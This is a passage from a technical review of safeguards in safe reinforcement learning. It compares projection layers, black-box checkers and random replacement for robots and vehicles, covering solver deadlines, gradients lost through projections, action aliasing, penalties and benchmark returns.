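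Nguyen and Donti found the same pattern with FSNet, the layer that reduces the total constraint violation step by step. It handled 2,000 convex problems with 100 variables in 0.12 s, compared with 3.8 s for a conventional solver and 13.7 s for a network followed by an exact projection. When the problems came one at a time, FSNet took about 90 ms each and the conventional solver about 70 ms.

FSNet sends gradients back through its iterations, and tracking every iteration nearly doubled the training time, from 0.35 to 0.69 hours. Tracking only the first ten cut training to 0.49 hours and gave equally good solutions, but tracking none made the solutions clearly worse.

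Πnet needs less computation on these benchmarks than it would on many robots, because the benchmarks' constraint matrix never changes. Πnet can therefore do the slow step of its projection, which scales as n³, once in advance. Each iteration then takes about n² operations. On OptLayer's robot arm, the torque and collision rows of the matrix change with the pose, so Πnet would have to repeat the n³ step for every state.

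### Missing the deadline

Average times are a poor guide to whether a safeguard will always finish before the machine has to act. On the 1,000-variable problems, OSQP's median time was 60 ms, but its slowest solution took 950 ms. A controller that acts every 100 ms would usually get its answer in time, but occasionally the answer could be as much as 850 ms late. Solving can also take longer in difficult states. In tests by Frey and colleagues, tightening the action limits nearly doubled acados's time and raised that of an older program, mpc.pytorch, from 59 to 1,697 ms.

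Stopping a solver early does not generally produce a safe action. Πnet's intermediate results satisfy the equations exactly but can violate the inequalities. For the two motors, s would equal a₁ + a₂ but could exceed 1. Running a fixed number of iterations, as Πnet and OptLayer do, makes the computing time predictable but not the accuracy. Dalal and colleagues' formula for a single active limit has no iterations to interrupt, so it avoids this problem.

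A checker with a stored fallback can treat a missed deadline as a rejection. Suppose the car is coasting at 4 m/s, 5 m from the wall. If a projection layer misses one half-second deadline and the car keeps coasting, the car can no longer stop in time. A checker that misses the same deadline applies the stored braking command, and the car stops short of the wall, so repeated timeouts would make the car slow but not unsafe.

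This protection comes from the fallback, not from the yes-or-no answer. A checker that is still sampling random actions at the deadline has nothing to execute either, but a predictive safety filter can fall back on the unused part of its last successful plan.

### The cost in engineering time

General-purpose software is easier for the engineer to set up but slower to run. With cvxpylayers, the engineer only has to write down the projection, whereas acados requires the discrete-time equations of motion in a particular symbolic format. Frey and colleagues also recommend setting up two solvers, one that uses approximate second derivatives to find the solution quickly and another that uses exact second derivatives to compute the gradient.

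Fast layers also need tuning. On the 1,000-variable problems, Πnet needed 350 iterations with automatic tuning alone, but only 50 when the software first rescaled the constraint matrix. The tuning took about two minutes. DC3, which completes and then corrects a network's output, diverged on the same problems until Grontas and colleagues reduced its correction step size to 10⁻⁸.

A black-box checker can reuse an existing simulator without derivatives or a special format. The engineer instead works on the fallback, such as the recovery policy Bastani trained for the cart, and on showing that the checker never accepts an unsafe plan.

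## What can the learner learn from a gradient through the safeguard?

Training with a projection in the policy took up to twelve times as long as training with the same projection in the environment. Placing the projection in the policy gives the learner an exact gradient, but that gradient only shows how to move the executed action along the boundary of the safe action set, not away from it.

### The gradient that reaches the policy

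Suppose a deterministic policy with weights θ proposes p in state x, and the projection turns p into the executed action a. The critic estimates the value q(x, a) of the executed action. The chain rule then gives the policy gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ (∂p/∂θ)ᵀ (∂a/∂p)ᵀ ∇ₐq(x, a) ].

The last factor gives the direction to move the executed action to increase its value. The middle factor converts that direction into one for the proposed action, and the first factor converts the result into a change in the policy's weights. An unprotected policy has the same gradient without the middle factor. When the proposed action is already safe, the middle factor is the identity matrix.

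Take again the two motors that share a power supply, with a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1, and let the policy propose (2, 1). The total is 2 too high, so the projection takes 1 from each motor and returns (1, 0). The derivative is again

∂a/∂p = [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]].

| Critic's gradient at (1, 0) | Gradient that reaches the proposal |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

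If only the first motor needs more power, the gradient moves the policy toward shifting power from the second motor to the first. If both need more or both need less, the gradient vanishes.

Both zeros are correct, because a small change of the proposal in either direction leaves the executed action at (1, 0). The zero in the direction (1, 1) does no harm, since the supply can deliver no more power. The zero in the direction (−1, −1) is an obstacle, because both motors should run more gently and safe actions that do this exist, but the policy would have to lower each number by more than 1 before the executed action moved in that direction. Walter and colleagues point out that this loss of gradient is worst when the best action is safe, and that it can leave the optimization stuck indefinitely. Updates from other states may still shift the proposal, because all states share the network's weights,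 but nothing directs that shift toward the gentler actions.

The car has only one action dimension, so none of the gradient passes through the safeguard. If the policy proposes +1 at 5 m and 4 m/s and the best action is −1.5, the policy gets no signal to brake harder.

Each additional limit can remove another direction from the gradient. Suppose the second motor cannot run backwards, so that a₂ ≥ 0. The safeguard then maps the proposal (2, 0.5) to the corner (1, 0), where both limits push on the action and the gradient through the safeguard is zero.

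Curved boundaries weaken even the part that remains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* derives the general middle factor,

M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ.

The columns of N are mutually perpendicular unit vectors tangent to the boundary. H is the identity plus a term for the boundary's curvature, which grows with the force needed to hold the action at the limit. On a flat boundary, M reduces to NNᵀ, which is the matrix above for the motors. If the safe set is a disc of radius r and the proposal lies outside it at distance R from the centre, the gradient keeps a fraction r/R of its component along the boundary. At R = 2r, half of this useful component is lost.

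### Leaving out the derivative

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* shows that the gradient is generally biased if the learner executes the projected action but updates the policy as if there were no projection.

The bias appears as soon as two states share a weight. Suppose a policy proposes the same acceleration θ = +1 in two states that occur equally often. In the first, near the wall, the safeguard lowers it to −0.94, and the critic's value would rise by 3 for each extra m/s². In the second, on an open road, +1 is safe but too high, and the value falls by 1 for each extra m/s². Raising θ slightly doesn't change the executed action near the wall, so the middle factor there is 0 and the correct gradient is ½(0 × 3 − 1) = −0.5, which lowers θ. Without the middle factor, the gradient is ½(3 − 1) = +1, which raises θ and so reduces the value on the open road without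 changing anything near the wall.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, found a large effect of this kind with a four-legged robot navigating among obstacles. Their filter predicts a stopping manoeuvre and checks 120 laser measurements at 20 future moments, giving 2,400 distance conditions. A smooth approximation of the minimum combines these with the other conditions into a single constraint, so the projection has a formula with an exact derivative. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy. When they replaced the derivative of the projection with the identity matrix, the success rate in environments very unlike the training ones fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

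The robot's commands have three dimensions (forward, sideways and turning speed), and a single limit removes the gradient along only one of them, which probably makes this a favourable case for an exact gradient. The ablation also compares a correct derivative with an incorrect one, so it does not show how well a safeguard in the environment, which needs no derivative, would have worked.

### Projecting after training

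A learner can also ignore the safe set while it finds the action it rates best, then project that action onto the set. This happens when an engineer adds a projection to Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* shows that the projected action may not be the best safe action.

For the motors, suppose the value is

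q(a) = −(a₁ − 2)² − 4(a₂ − 1)².

The best action overall is (2, 1), and its projection (1, 0) has the value −5. But (0.4, 0.6) is also safe and has a higher value, −3.2. The projection subtracts the same amount for both motors, although an error in the second reduces the value four times as much as an equal error in the first.

A gradient through the projection would correct this. At (1, 0) the critic's gradient is (2, 8). The projection passes only the component along the boundary, (−3, 3), back to the proposal, so the policy shifts power to the second motor. The policy stops changing when the executed action is (0.4, 0.6), where the critic's gradient is (3.2, 3.2) and its component along the boundary is zero. The learner needs only this component here because the best safe action lies on the boundary.

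The 2020 paper's remedy for Q-learning is to maximize the learned value directly over the safe set. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) keeps the projection but weights distance by the curvature of the value function. With weights of 1 and 4, the safe action closest to (2, 1) is exactly (0.4, 0.6). In Lin and Xu's simulation of a quadrotor that had to track a path and avoid obstacles, the weighted projection lost less value than the ordinary one and was fast enough for real-time use.

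### Action aliasing and the flat critic

The gradient is missing a direction because the projection maps different proposals to the same action. The proposals (1.5, 0.5), (2, 1) and (3, 2) all become (1, 0), so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. At a corner of the safe set, a whole wedge of proposals maps to one executed action.

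When the safeguard is part of the policy, aliasing causes what Lin and colleagues named the zero-gradient problem. They compare it to a known problem with the rectified linear unit, a common neural network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. If actions must not be negative, projection does the same thing, so a policy whose output is negative gets no gradient. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals may lie far outside the safe set.

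With the safeguard in the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposal, and aliasing makes that value constant along each line of proposals that share an executed action. If q_env is the value of a proposal, then q_env(x, p) = q(x, a(p)), and so

∇ₚq_env(x, p) = (∂a/∂p)ᵀ ∇ₐq(x, a).

This is the same product as before, so for the same policy, a perfect critic would give the same gradient in either arrangement, with the same direction missing.

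The critic is a neural network fitted to a limited number of samples, so its estimate changes smoothly, and some of the slope from inside the safe set tends to continue past the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this approximation error may ease the problem when the safeguard is part of the environment. But a derivative computed through the projection always lacks the perpendicular component, however accurate the critic is.

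They illustrated the difference with a quadrotor in one fixed state, whose best action was safe. They first trained a critic, then let the policy improve for 50 steps. The policy reached the best action only without a safeguard. With the safeguard in the environment, it settled on an unsafe proposal. With the safeguard in the policy, it failed to improve in the direction perpendicular to the safety boundary.

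A learner can still stall when its critic is imperfect. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners with a barrier-function filter in the environment, and 4 of 10 runs stalled. Their measurements linked the stalls to a flat critic. Penalizing the filter's corrections removed the stalls, but training the critic on executed actions did not.

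### When both arrangements learn the same thing

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal values. In both, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the safeguard corrects it, and the corrected action leads to a reward and a next state. Any safe policy also has a counterpart in the environment arrangement, a policy that proposes the same safe actions itself.

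Approaches with the same optimum can still learn differently, but for one group of algorithms even the updates are identical. Training a stochastic policy requires the probability of its action, which is hard to work with after a projection. Suppose the car's policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 83% of the draws exceed −0.94, and the safeguard changes all of them to exactly −0.94. The executed action then has no ordinary probability density, because most of the probability is on a single point.

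*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* proves that the learner can avoid the difficulty by using the probability of the raw proposal together with the advantage of the executed action:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, a) ∇ log π(p | x) ].

The advantage A is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The formula is unbiased and contains no derivative of the projection.

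Many such algorithms estimate the advantage from terms of the form

δ = r + γv(x′) − v(x),

where r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, and v is a critic that depends only on the state. None of these terms changes if the engineer relabels the correction as part of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues therefore prove that two runs with the same starting weights stay identical throughout training. For these algorithms, computing a derivative of the projection would be wasted effort.

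The stochastic learner still suffers from aliasing, because all draws above −0.94 have the same advantage. It learns to brake harder only from draws that are already safe, which are about 17% of draws when the mean is 0 and fewer than 3% when it is +1.

The two arrangements differ for deterministic policies, which normally use a critic that depends on the action. The critic learns about executed actions in the policy arrangement and about proposed actions in the other. Only the policy arrangement multiplies the critic's gradient by the derivative of the projection. The proofs do not cover SAC, which Cinun and Hu used, although its policy is stochastic.

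### Restoring the missing direction

When the safeguard is part of the policy, the simplest remedy is a distance loss, which adds w‖p − a‖² to the policy's loss, where w sets its strength. For the motors' proposal (2, 1), the difference between proposal and correction is (1, 1), the direction that the projection removes from the gradient, so the distance loss pushes the proposal straight back toward the safe set.

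The push weakens as the proposal gets closer to the limit. For the car, the proposal +1 lies 1.94 above the limit of −0.94. If each update removes a fifth of the excess, 0.21 remains after ten updates, and the proposal never crosses the limit. That suits a task whose best safe action lies on the boundary. If the best action is −1.5, the policy needs noise or updates from other states to move the proposal past the limit, after which the ordinary gradient applies.

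Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead. This is a second network, trained on raw proposals, that predicts the discounted sum of w‖p − a‖² over the current and all later steps. The policy then follows

∇J(θ) = E[ (∂p/∂θ)ᵀ (∂a/∂p)ᵀ ∇ₐq(x, a) ] − E[ (∂p/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₚq_pen(x, p) ].

The second term contains no derivative of the projection, so the projection cannot zero it out. The term also accounts for later corrections. Braking harder now slows the car and may avoid a correction at the next step, so the penalty critic can move the policy into the interior of the safe set. However, the penalty changes the objective, since the policy now trades reward against corrections. When the safeguard is part of the environment, subtracting the same penalty from the reward has the same effect.

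*SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work beside people, softens the projection itself during training. The softened version minimizes

½‖a − p‖² + (κ/2) max(0, n·a − b)²

for each limit n·a ≤ b, so it discourages violations without forbidding them. If n has length 1 and only one limit matters, a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the perpendicular component survives. With κ = 9, the car's proposal of +1 becomes −0.75 and a tenth of the gradient gets through. Since −0.75 is unsafe, the softened result can serve only for training, and the robot still needs an exact safeguard.

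### Returns on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared these options on the four simulated tasks they used to measure training time. In the two balancing tasks, the pendulum and the quadrotor, safety and performance align because the safe set surrounds the target state. In the navigation task they conflict, because the point robot has to take the shortest path to a goal and at least one of three obstacles is in the way. In the building task, the reward is higher for low electricity cost and a steady temperature, and whether safety and performance align depends on which of the two matters more at the time.

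They trained each version seven times and evaluated every run on ten random seeds. They tuned the learning algorithms without a safeguard, kept those settings, and tried four values of w (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2). These are the average returns with TD3, the deterministic algorithm, at the best w for each entry. Values closer to zero are better.

| Safeguard and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
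|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, no penalty | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, penalty in the reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy, gradient only | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, distance loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Using the plain gradient was clearly worse than ignoring the gradient on three of the four tasks, but slightly better on the pendulum. Several runs with the plain gradient never converged.

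Correcting the safeguard in the policy changed the ranking. On every task, at least one corrected version matched or beat the penalized safeguard in the environment, according to the paper's statistical tests. The penalty critic did better on the balancing tasks and in the building, while the distance loss did better in navigation. This fits the geometry of the tasks, since the distance loss stops at the boundary of the safe set and falls short when the best action lies inside it. In navigation, the best safe action is usually on the boundary, and the distance loss, which is simpler, gets there more efficiently.

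The comparison somewhat favours the policy side, which had two remedies with four weights each, while the environment side had one remedy with four weights. The returns also varied widely. In navigation, their standard deviation was about 18 for the distance loss and 21 for the environment penalty, much larger than the gap of 7 between their averages. The evidence for the plain gradient's failures is stronger than the evidence that any one corrected method is best. Kasaura and colleagues also found a simple baseline surprisingly effective in an earlier benchmark on robot control.

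Policies with good returns sometimes still relied on the safeguard to stay safe. The quadrotor with the plain gradient needed almost 200 interventions per evaluation episode. The penalty critic reduced this to 135 at its best weight, and the environment penalty to 46, with nearly the same return. On the pendulum, the version with the best return needed about 17 interventions, while the unpenalized environment version needed almost none.

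The results with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a stochastic algorithm with a state-value critic, support the proof. Without remedies, the two arrangements gave the same returns, down to the last published digit.

| Remedy with A2C | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, either arrangement | −177.1 | −66.1 | −19.5 | −14.1 |
| Penalty in the reward | −24.6 | −50.3 | −22.0 | −13.4 |
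| Distance loss on the policy's mean | −7.1 | −58.6 | −24.8 | – |

The published distance-loss results for the building task are identical to the TD3 results, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The penalty critic and the reward penalty should again be equivalent in theory. Their results were identical on three tasks but differed slightly on the building task.

Aliasing severely impaired the stochastic learner on the pendulum, where it needed 170 interventions per episode, and the distance loss fixed the problem. In navigation, every remedy made the results worse. With w at 1 or 2, a penalty meant to reduce interventions raised them from 57 to 100 per episode, and the robot's return fell below −50.

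### Frank-Wolfe updates

Lin and colleagues avoid the derivative of the projection entirely. Their method, named after the Frank-Wolfe algorithm from optimization, computes a better safe action for each state and trains the network to imitate it:

1. Project the proposal onto the safe set, without computing a derivative.
2. Take the critic's gradient at that safe action.
3. Find the point c of the safe set that lies furthest in the direction of this gradient.
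4. Move a small fraction of the way from the projected action toward c. The result is safe because the set is convex.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its raw proposal and this reference action.

For the car, the projection of +1 is −0.94. If the critic rates harder braking higher, c is −2, and moving a tenth of the way from −0.94 to c gives a reference of about −1.05. The network's output moves from +1 toward this reference. Because the reference lies inside the safe set, the output can cross the boundary, which it cannot do with the distance loss.

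Lin and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and a policy stored in a table, the policy never gets worse and the possible improvement within the safe set shrinks to zero. The proof does not extend to neural networks. Without constraints, the neural-network version of their method reduces to DDPG, the algorithm from which TD3 developed.

They compared it with three versions of DDPG, using five random seeds. One version uses OptLayer as the policy's last layer and sends the gradient through it. The tasks were distributing 150 bicycles among five stations, dividing data traffic among network links, reaching with a two-joint arm under a torque limit, and making the half-cheetah, a simulated animal with six joints, run under a limit on total power.

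| Task | Frank-Wolfe | Projection only | Projection with penalty | Gradient through the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | −15,132 | −16,123 | −16,123 | −16,686 |
| Network | 13,771 | 1,514 | 9,010 | 1,668 |
| Two-joint arm | −4.76 | −11.15 | −8.66 | −7.25 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,513 | 2,747 | 3,065 | 1,399 |

On the bicycle task, Lin and colleagues measured the gradient on both sides of the layer. It was never zero for the executed action but mostly close to zero for the proposed action, and the policy barely improved. This is direct evidence that the layer, rather than a poor critic, removed the signal. The bicycle constraints are also a hard case, because the numbers of bicycles at the stations must add up to the total and no station may exceed its capacity, so the projected action can easily end up in a corner of the feasible set.

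The Frank-Wolfe policy also learned to propose safe actions. On the half-cheetah, its raw proposals broke the limit in 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for three standard stochastic algorithms.

The two projection baselines are also flawed, because their critics learned only from executed actions while the policy updates used the critic's gradient at raw proposals, where the critic had no data. Markgraf and colleagues' environment arrangement avoids this mismatch by training its critic on the proposals. Their study did not include Frank-Wolfe updates, and it remains unclear how these would compare with a penalty critic. The Frank-Wolfe method also needs a formula for the safe set, because step 3 searches the whole set for its furthest point.

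### Learning through a differentiable simulator

The algorithms so far estimate the effect of an action from experience. A differentiable simulator can compute it, because the program supplies the derivatives of the next state and the reward. For a single step from state x to x′, the derivative of the reward with respect to the proposal is

dr/dp = (∂r/∂a + ∂r/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂a) · ∂a/∂p.

The safeguard's derivative, ∂a/∂p, comes last in this chain. If a checker replaces the proposal with full braking, ∂a/∂p is zero and the learner gets no gradient for that proposal from this step, however accurate the simulator is.

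A projection can break the same link, as it does for the car, but the corrected action still depends on the state, which earlier actions influence. At 5 m and 4 m/s, the highest safe acceleration rises by about 0.99 m/s² for each extra metre of distance and by about 2.25 m/s² for each 1 m/s reduction in speed. Accelerating by 1 m/s² less in the previous half second would therefore have raised the limit by about 1.25 m/s². If that earlier action was safe, a gradient through the simulator and the projection can carry this information back to it. A checker that falls back to full braking provides no such gradient, because full braking is −2 m/s² in every state.

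Walter and colleagues built safeguards for this kind of learning. They used SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), which differentiates through short stretches of simulation and uses a critic to estimate the reward after each stretch. They tested both projection and a ray mask, which pulls every action toward the centre of the safe set in proportion to the available room.

For the car, the centre of the safe interval is −1.47 m/s². The ray mask compresses the 3.47 m/s² between the centre and full throttle into the 0.53 m/s² between the centre and the limit. It changes a proposal of +1 m/s² to −1.09 m/s² and passes back 15% of the gradient instead of none. The disadvantage is that the mask also changes actions that are already safe, such as −1 m/s², which becomes −1.40 m/s².

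A hyperbolic variant disturbs safe actions less, moving −1 to −1.09, but its derivative at a proposal of +1 is only about 0.0004. This meets the mathematical condition that no direction vanishes entirely, but the learner still learns hardly anything about proposals far from the safe set.

Walter and colleagues ran ten random seeds on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a building's energy system. Their averages exclude runs that never converged.

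| Training with SHAC | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Energy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −8 (1 stuck) | −157 | −114,164 (1 stuck) |
| Projection | −8 (2 stuck) | −333 | −89,167 |
| Ray mask | −8 | −251 | −8,793 |

They attribute the stuck pendulum runs with projection to a complete loss of the gradient, since the pendulum has only one action dimension. On the quadrotor, projection roughly doubled the shortfall, and several runs learned very slowly or stopped learning. Adding a distance loss returned the quadrotor to the level of unprotected training and left fewer pendulum runs stuck, though some still were. The hyperbolic mask by itself did worse than projection on the balancing tasks, but with a distance loss it gave the best quadrotor results and had no stuck runs.

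They also tried replacing the ray mask's derivative with the identity matrix, much as Cinun and Hu did with their projection. On the quadrotor, this matched unprotected training, but five of the 30 runs across the three tasks got stuck. The best actions in a balancing task are mostly safe, so an unmodified gradient points the right way. In the energy system, some of the actions with the highest reward are unsafe, so the unmodified gradient can point the wrong way. The four-legged robot's obstacles plausibly make some of its highest-reward actions unsafe too, which would explain why the identity matrix did so badly there.

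The value of the approach also depends on the simulator's gradients. With the ray mask, SHAC scored −251 on the quadrotor, compared with −377 for SAC and −379 for the on-policy algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). Neither SAC nor PPO uses derivatives of the simulator or the safeguard. In the energy system, where weather and demand add a lot of noise, PPO with a projection reached −2,293 in the seven runs that converged, far better than SHAC with any safeguard in the table.

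## What can the learner learn from a rejection?

A black-box checker supplies no gradient, but the learner still receives the action the policy proposed, the action the machine took instead and the reward that followed. How much it can learn from them depends on which of the two actions the training record contains and on whether the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for rejected actions.

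### Four ways to record a changed action

A training record normally contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a safeguard changes the action, the record could contain either the action the policy proposed or the one the safeguard substituted. Suppose a car is 5 m from a wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s. The policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², and the checker substitutes full braking. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in the record. In all of them, the reward and the next state come from what the car actually did.

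| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +1 | r |
| Proposed action with penalty | +1 | r minus a penalty |
| Executed action | −2 | r |
| Both | +1 in one record, −2 in another | r minus a penalty in the first, r in the second |

A learner that records the proposed action treats the safeguard as part of the environment. If the safeguard replaces both +1 and +2 with hard braking (−2), the learner gives them the same value and cannot tell that either is unsafe. This is called action aliasing. Both proposals even get a high value if hard braking is the best action in that state. A penalty for rejected proposals lowers their value below that of −2, which the safeguard accepts.

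Recording only the executed action gives the learner correct data about braking at −2 but none about proposals above −0.94, so the critic has to extrapolate their values. If its estimates are too high, the policy may keep making such proposals, and no later record will correct the critic. Recording both the proposed and executed actions provides the missing data.

Two of Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark methods, DPre+ and SPre+, project the action after the policy has chosen it, train the critic on the unprojected action and subtract a penalty for violations. In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) describe the rewards of these methods as fairly strong, but note that the policies still propose many forbidden actions and that the projections take a lot of computing time.

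### Why executed actions mislead on-policy learners

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that its own policy drew the recorded actions. Suppose the car's policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean μ = +1 and standard deviation 1. A record with action a and advantage A then contributes

A(a − μ)

to the gradient with respect to the mean. If the records contain the proposed actions, a − μ averages zero. An error that adds the same amount to every advantage therefore has no effect on average.

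The checker rejects about 97% of this policy's proposals. If the records contain the executed actions, nearly all of them are −2, so a − μ averages about −3. An error of +1 in every advantage then pushes the policy strongly toward braking, and an error of −1 pushes it just as strongly toward the throttle. Such errors are common early in training, when the critic is inaccurate.

PPO adds a further difficulty because it stops following an update once the probability of a recorded action has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. An action of −2 lies three standard deviations from the mean, so shifting the mean toward it by only 0.1 standard deviations raises its probability density by about 34%. PPO would stop the update before the mean had moved that far.

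*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) found that training PPO on executed actions severely hurt its performance. On a pendulum task with a maximum score of 1,000, the other PPO agents scored about 988, with or without the safeguard. Agents trained on executed actions scored 851 with the safeguard, which intervened about 28 times per 200-step episode. Without it, they scored 307 and let the pendulum fall after 65 steps on average. On two spacecraft-docking tasks, PPO agents trained this way docked in at most 3% of test episodes.

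SAC, an off-policy algorithm, did not have this problem on the pendulum and scored about 984 whichever action the records contained. Its critic can learn from an action that another controller chose, because training it requires only a record of the action and what happened afterward.

### Constant and growing penalties

A constant penalty subtracts the same amount for every rejection, so it needs only the checker's yes-or-no answer. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction needs a safe action to measure from. Krasowski and colleagues credit Wang (2022) with a penalty proportional to how far a projection moves the action.

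The two kinds differ most when the policy is far from the safe set. Let b = −0.94 be the car's highest safe acceleration, and let the policy again have a standard deviation of 1. Take a constant penalty of 1 and a growing penalty of 1 for each m/s² above b. The expected penalties rise with the policy's mean μ at the rates

constant: φ(b − μ)

growing: P(a > b),

where φ is the standard normal density and P(a > b) is the probability of an unsafe proposal. These rates measure how strongly each penalty pushes the policy toward harder braking.

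| Mean proposal | Push from the constant penalty | Push from the growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| +1 m/s² | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| +2 m/s² | 0.005 | 1.00 |

When the policy's proposals have a mean of +2, nearly all of them receive the same constant penalty, so the learner has almost no differences to learn from. A penalty that grows with distance from the safe set is still smaller at +1.5 than at +2. Close to the border, the constant penalty has an advantage. It penalizes a proposal of −0.93 in full, while a growing penalty is almost zero there and may let the policy settle just outside the safe set.

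With a black-box checker, the designer also has to decide which safe action to measure from. The fallback is readily available but can be a poor reference. For the car that has to steer around a post, the safe values run from −1 to −0.4 and from 0.4 to 1, and the stored fallback is −0.7. A proposal of 0.3 is only 0.1 from a safe value but 1.0 from the fallback. A penalty measured from the fallback pushes the policy left across the whole unsafe range, even at 0.3, where a small move to the right would be enough. Searching for a closer safe action gives a better distance but requires extra checks.

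The size of the penalty also matters. Krasowski and colleagues warn that on some tasks a learner might exploit the penalty or pursue the wrong goal because of it. For example, a car that loses more from one rejection than it gains from reaching its destination does best by staying parked.

Krasowski and colleagues got good results with a constant penalty, and Hamilton and colleagues also used constant penalties for interventions. Pham and colleagues, and later Markgraf and colleagues, used growing penalties. These results do not show which kind works better because the tasks and algorithms differ.

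### Replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement and projection with masking, which lets the policy choose only among safe actions. With a finite list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero. For continuous actions, they rescale the policy's full range to fit the safe range. For the car, this would turn a proposal of +1 into −1.20. Their version requires the two ranges to share a centre, and the car's ranges do not.

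Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and on a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it. The task in both cases was to stay near a balanced state. The methods used the same control invariant set, so they differed only in how they kept the action safe. The learning algorithms were TD3, SAC, the value-based algorithm DQN (deep Q-network), and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They trained every combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

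None of the learners with a safeguard violated the constraints. On the pendulum, most of them ended with almost the same reward as a learner without one. The clearest exceptions were PPO learners that used projection and recorded the executed action. The continuous version scored −1.14, compared with about −0.07 for most others, and needed an intervention at 76% of steps.

The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor. The table gives the average reward over 30 test episodes for learners that recorded their proposals without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

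| Algorithm | Random safe action | Backup controller | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

With DQN, random replacement scored −0.05 and projection −0.09. Krasowski and colleagues concluded that replacement performed best on average, but their main comparison used random replacement. In the table, random replacement averages −0.22, replacement with the backup controller −0.27, and projection −0.28. Since the backup controller scored almost the same as projection, the advantage seems to come more from choosing safe actions at random than from replacement itself.

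A random choice lets the learner explore the whole safe set. Projection repeatedly executes actions on the border of that set, which also leaves less freedom at the next step. If projection changes +1 to −0.94, the car ends the step with no spare distance, and full braking is the only safe action left. If a random draw gives −1.47, the middle of the safe range, any action from −2 to −1.30 is still safe at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the safe set.

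The intervention rates fit this explanation. For the four algorithms in the table, the safeguard changed about 43% of actions with projection, 23% with the backup controller and 11% with random replacement.

Masking gave mixed results. It did better than replacement and projection with TD3, at −0.16, but worse than both with continuous PPO, at −0.43.

The experiment also tested the four kinds of record. The next table shows the published quadrotor rewards, averaged separately for the two PPO versions and the three off-policy algorithms. "Replacement" means a random safe action.

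| Learner and safeguard | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, replacement | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.43 | −0.37 |
| PPO, projection | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Off-policy, replacement | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Off-policy, projection | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Over all five algorithms, the penalty improved the average modestly, from −0.18 to −0.16 with replacement and from −0.24 to −0.21 with projection. It did not help the off-policy learners that used replacement, and it slightly lowered the reward of continuous PPO with projection. The penalty reduced interventions more reliably. With discrete PPO and projection, the intervention rate fell from 46% to 2%.

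The executed action hurt PPO with both safeguards. Off-policy learners could use it without harm, and with projection it helped them slightly.

The OptLayer experiment did not show how much of the robot arm's faster learning came from the penalty. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiment, PPO did better with the penalty alone than with both records, for replacement as well as projection. The penalty may therefore have produced most of OptLayer's gain, although the OptLayer experiment used a different algorithm and task.

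### How far the comparison reaches

The quadrotor has two action dimensions and the pendulum has one, so a random search finds a safe action quickly. The search would be slow for a machine with many joints.

Both tasks also reward the machine for staying near the middle of its safe set. This favours replacement over projection, because projection moves actions to the border of the set. A task whose best actions lie on the border, such as driving close to a speed limit, could reverse the ranking.

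Krasowski and colleagues also included projection in their comparison without using its gradient, treating it as part of the environment. They considered it unclear whether a learner needs a corrected gradient or only a penalty. Markgraf and colleagues later found that a gradient through the projection can help, but only with a remedy for the direction missing from that gradient.

The best fallback seems to depend on the application. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues (2023) in which a fixed backup controller performed better than random safe actions.

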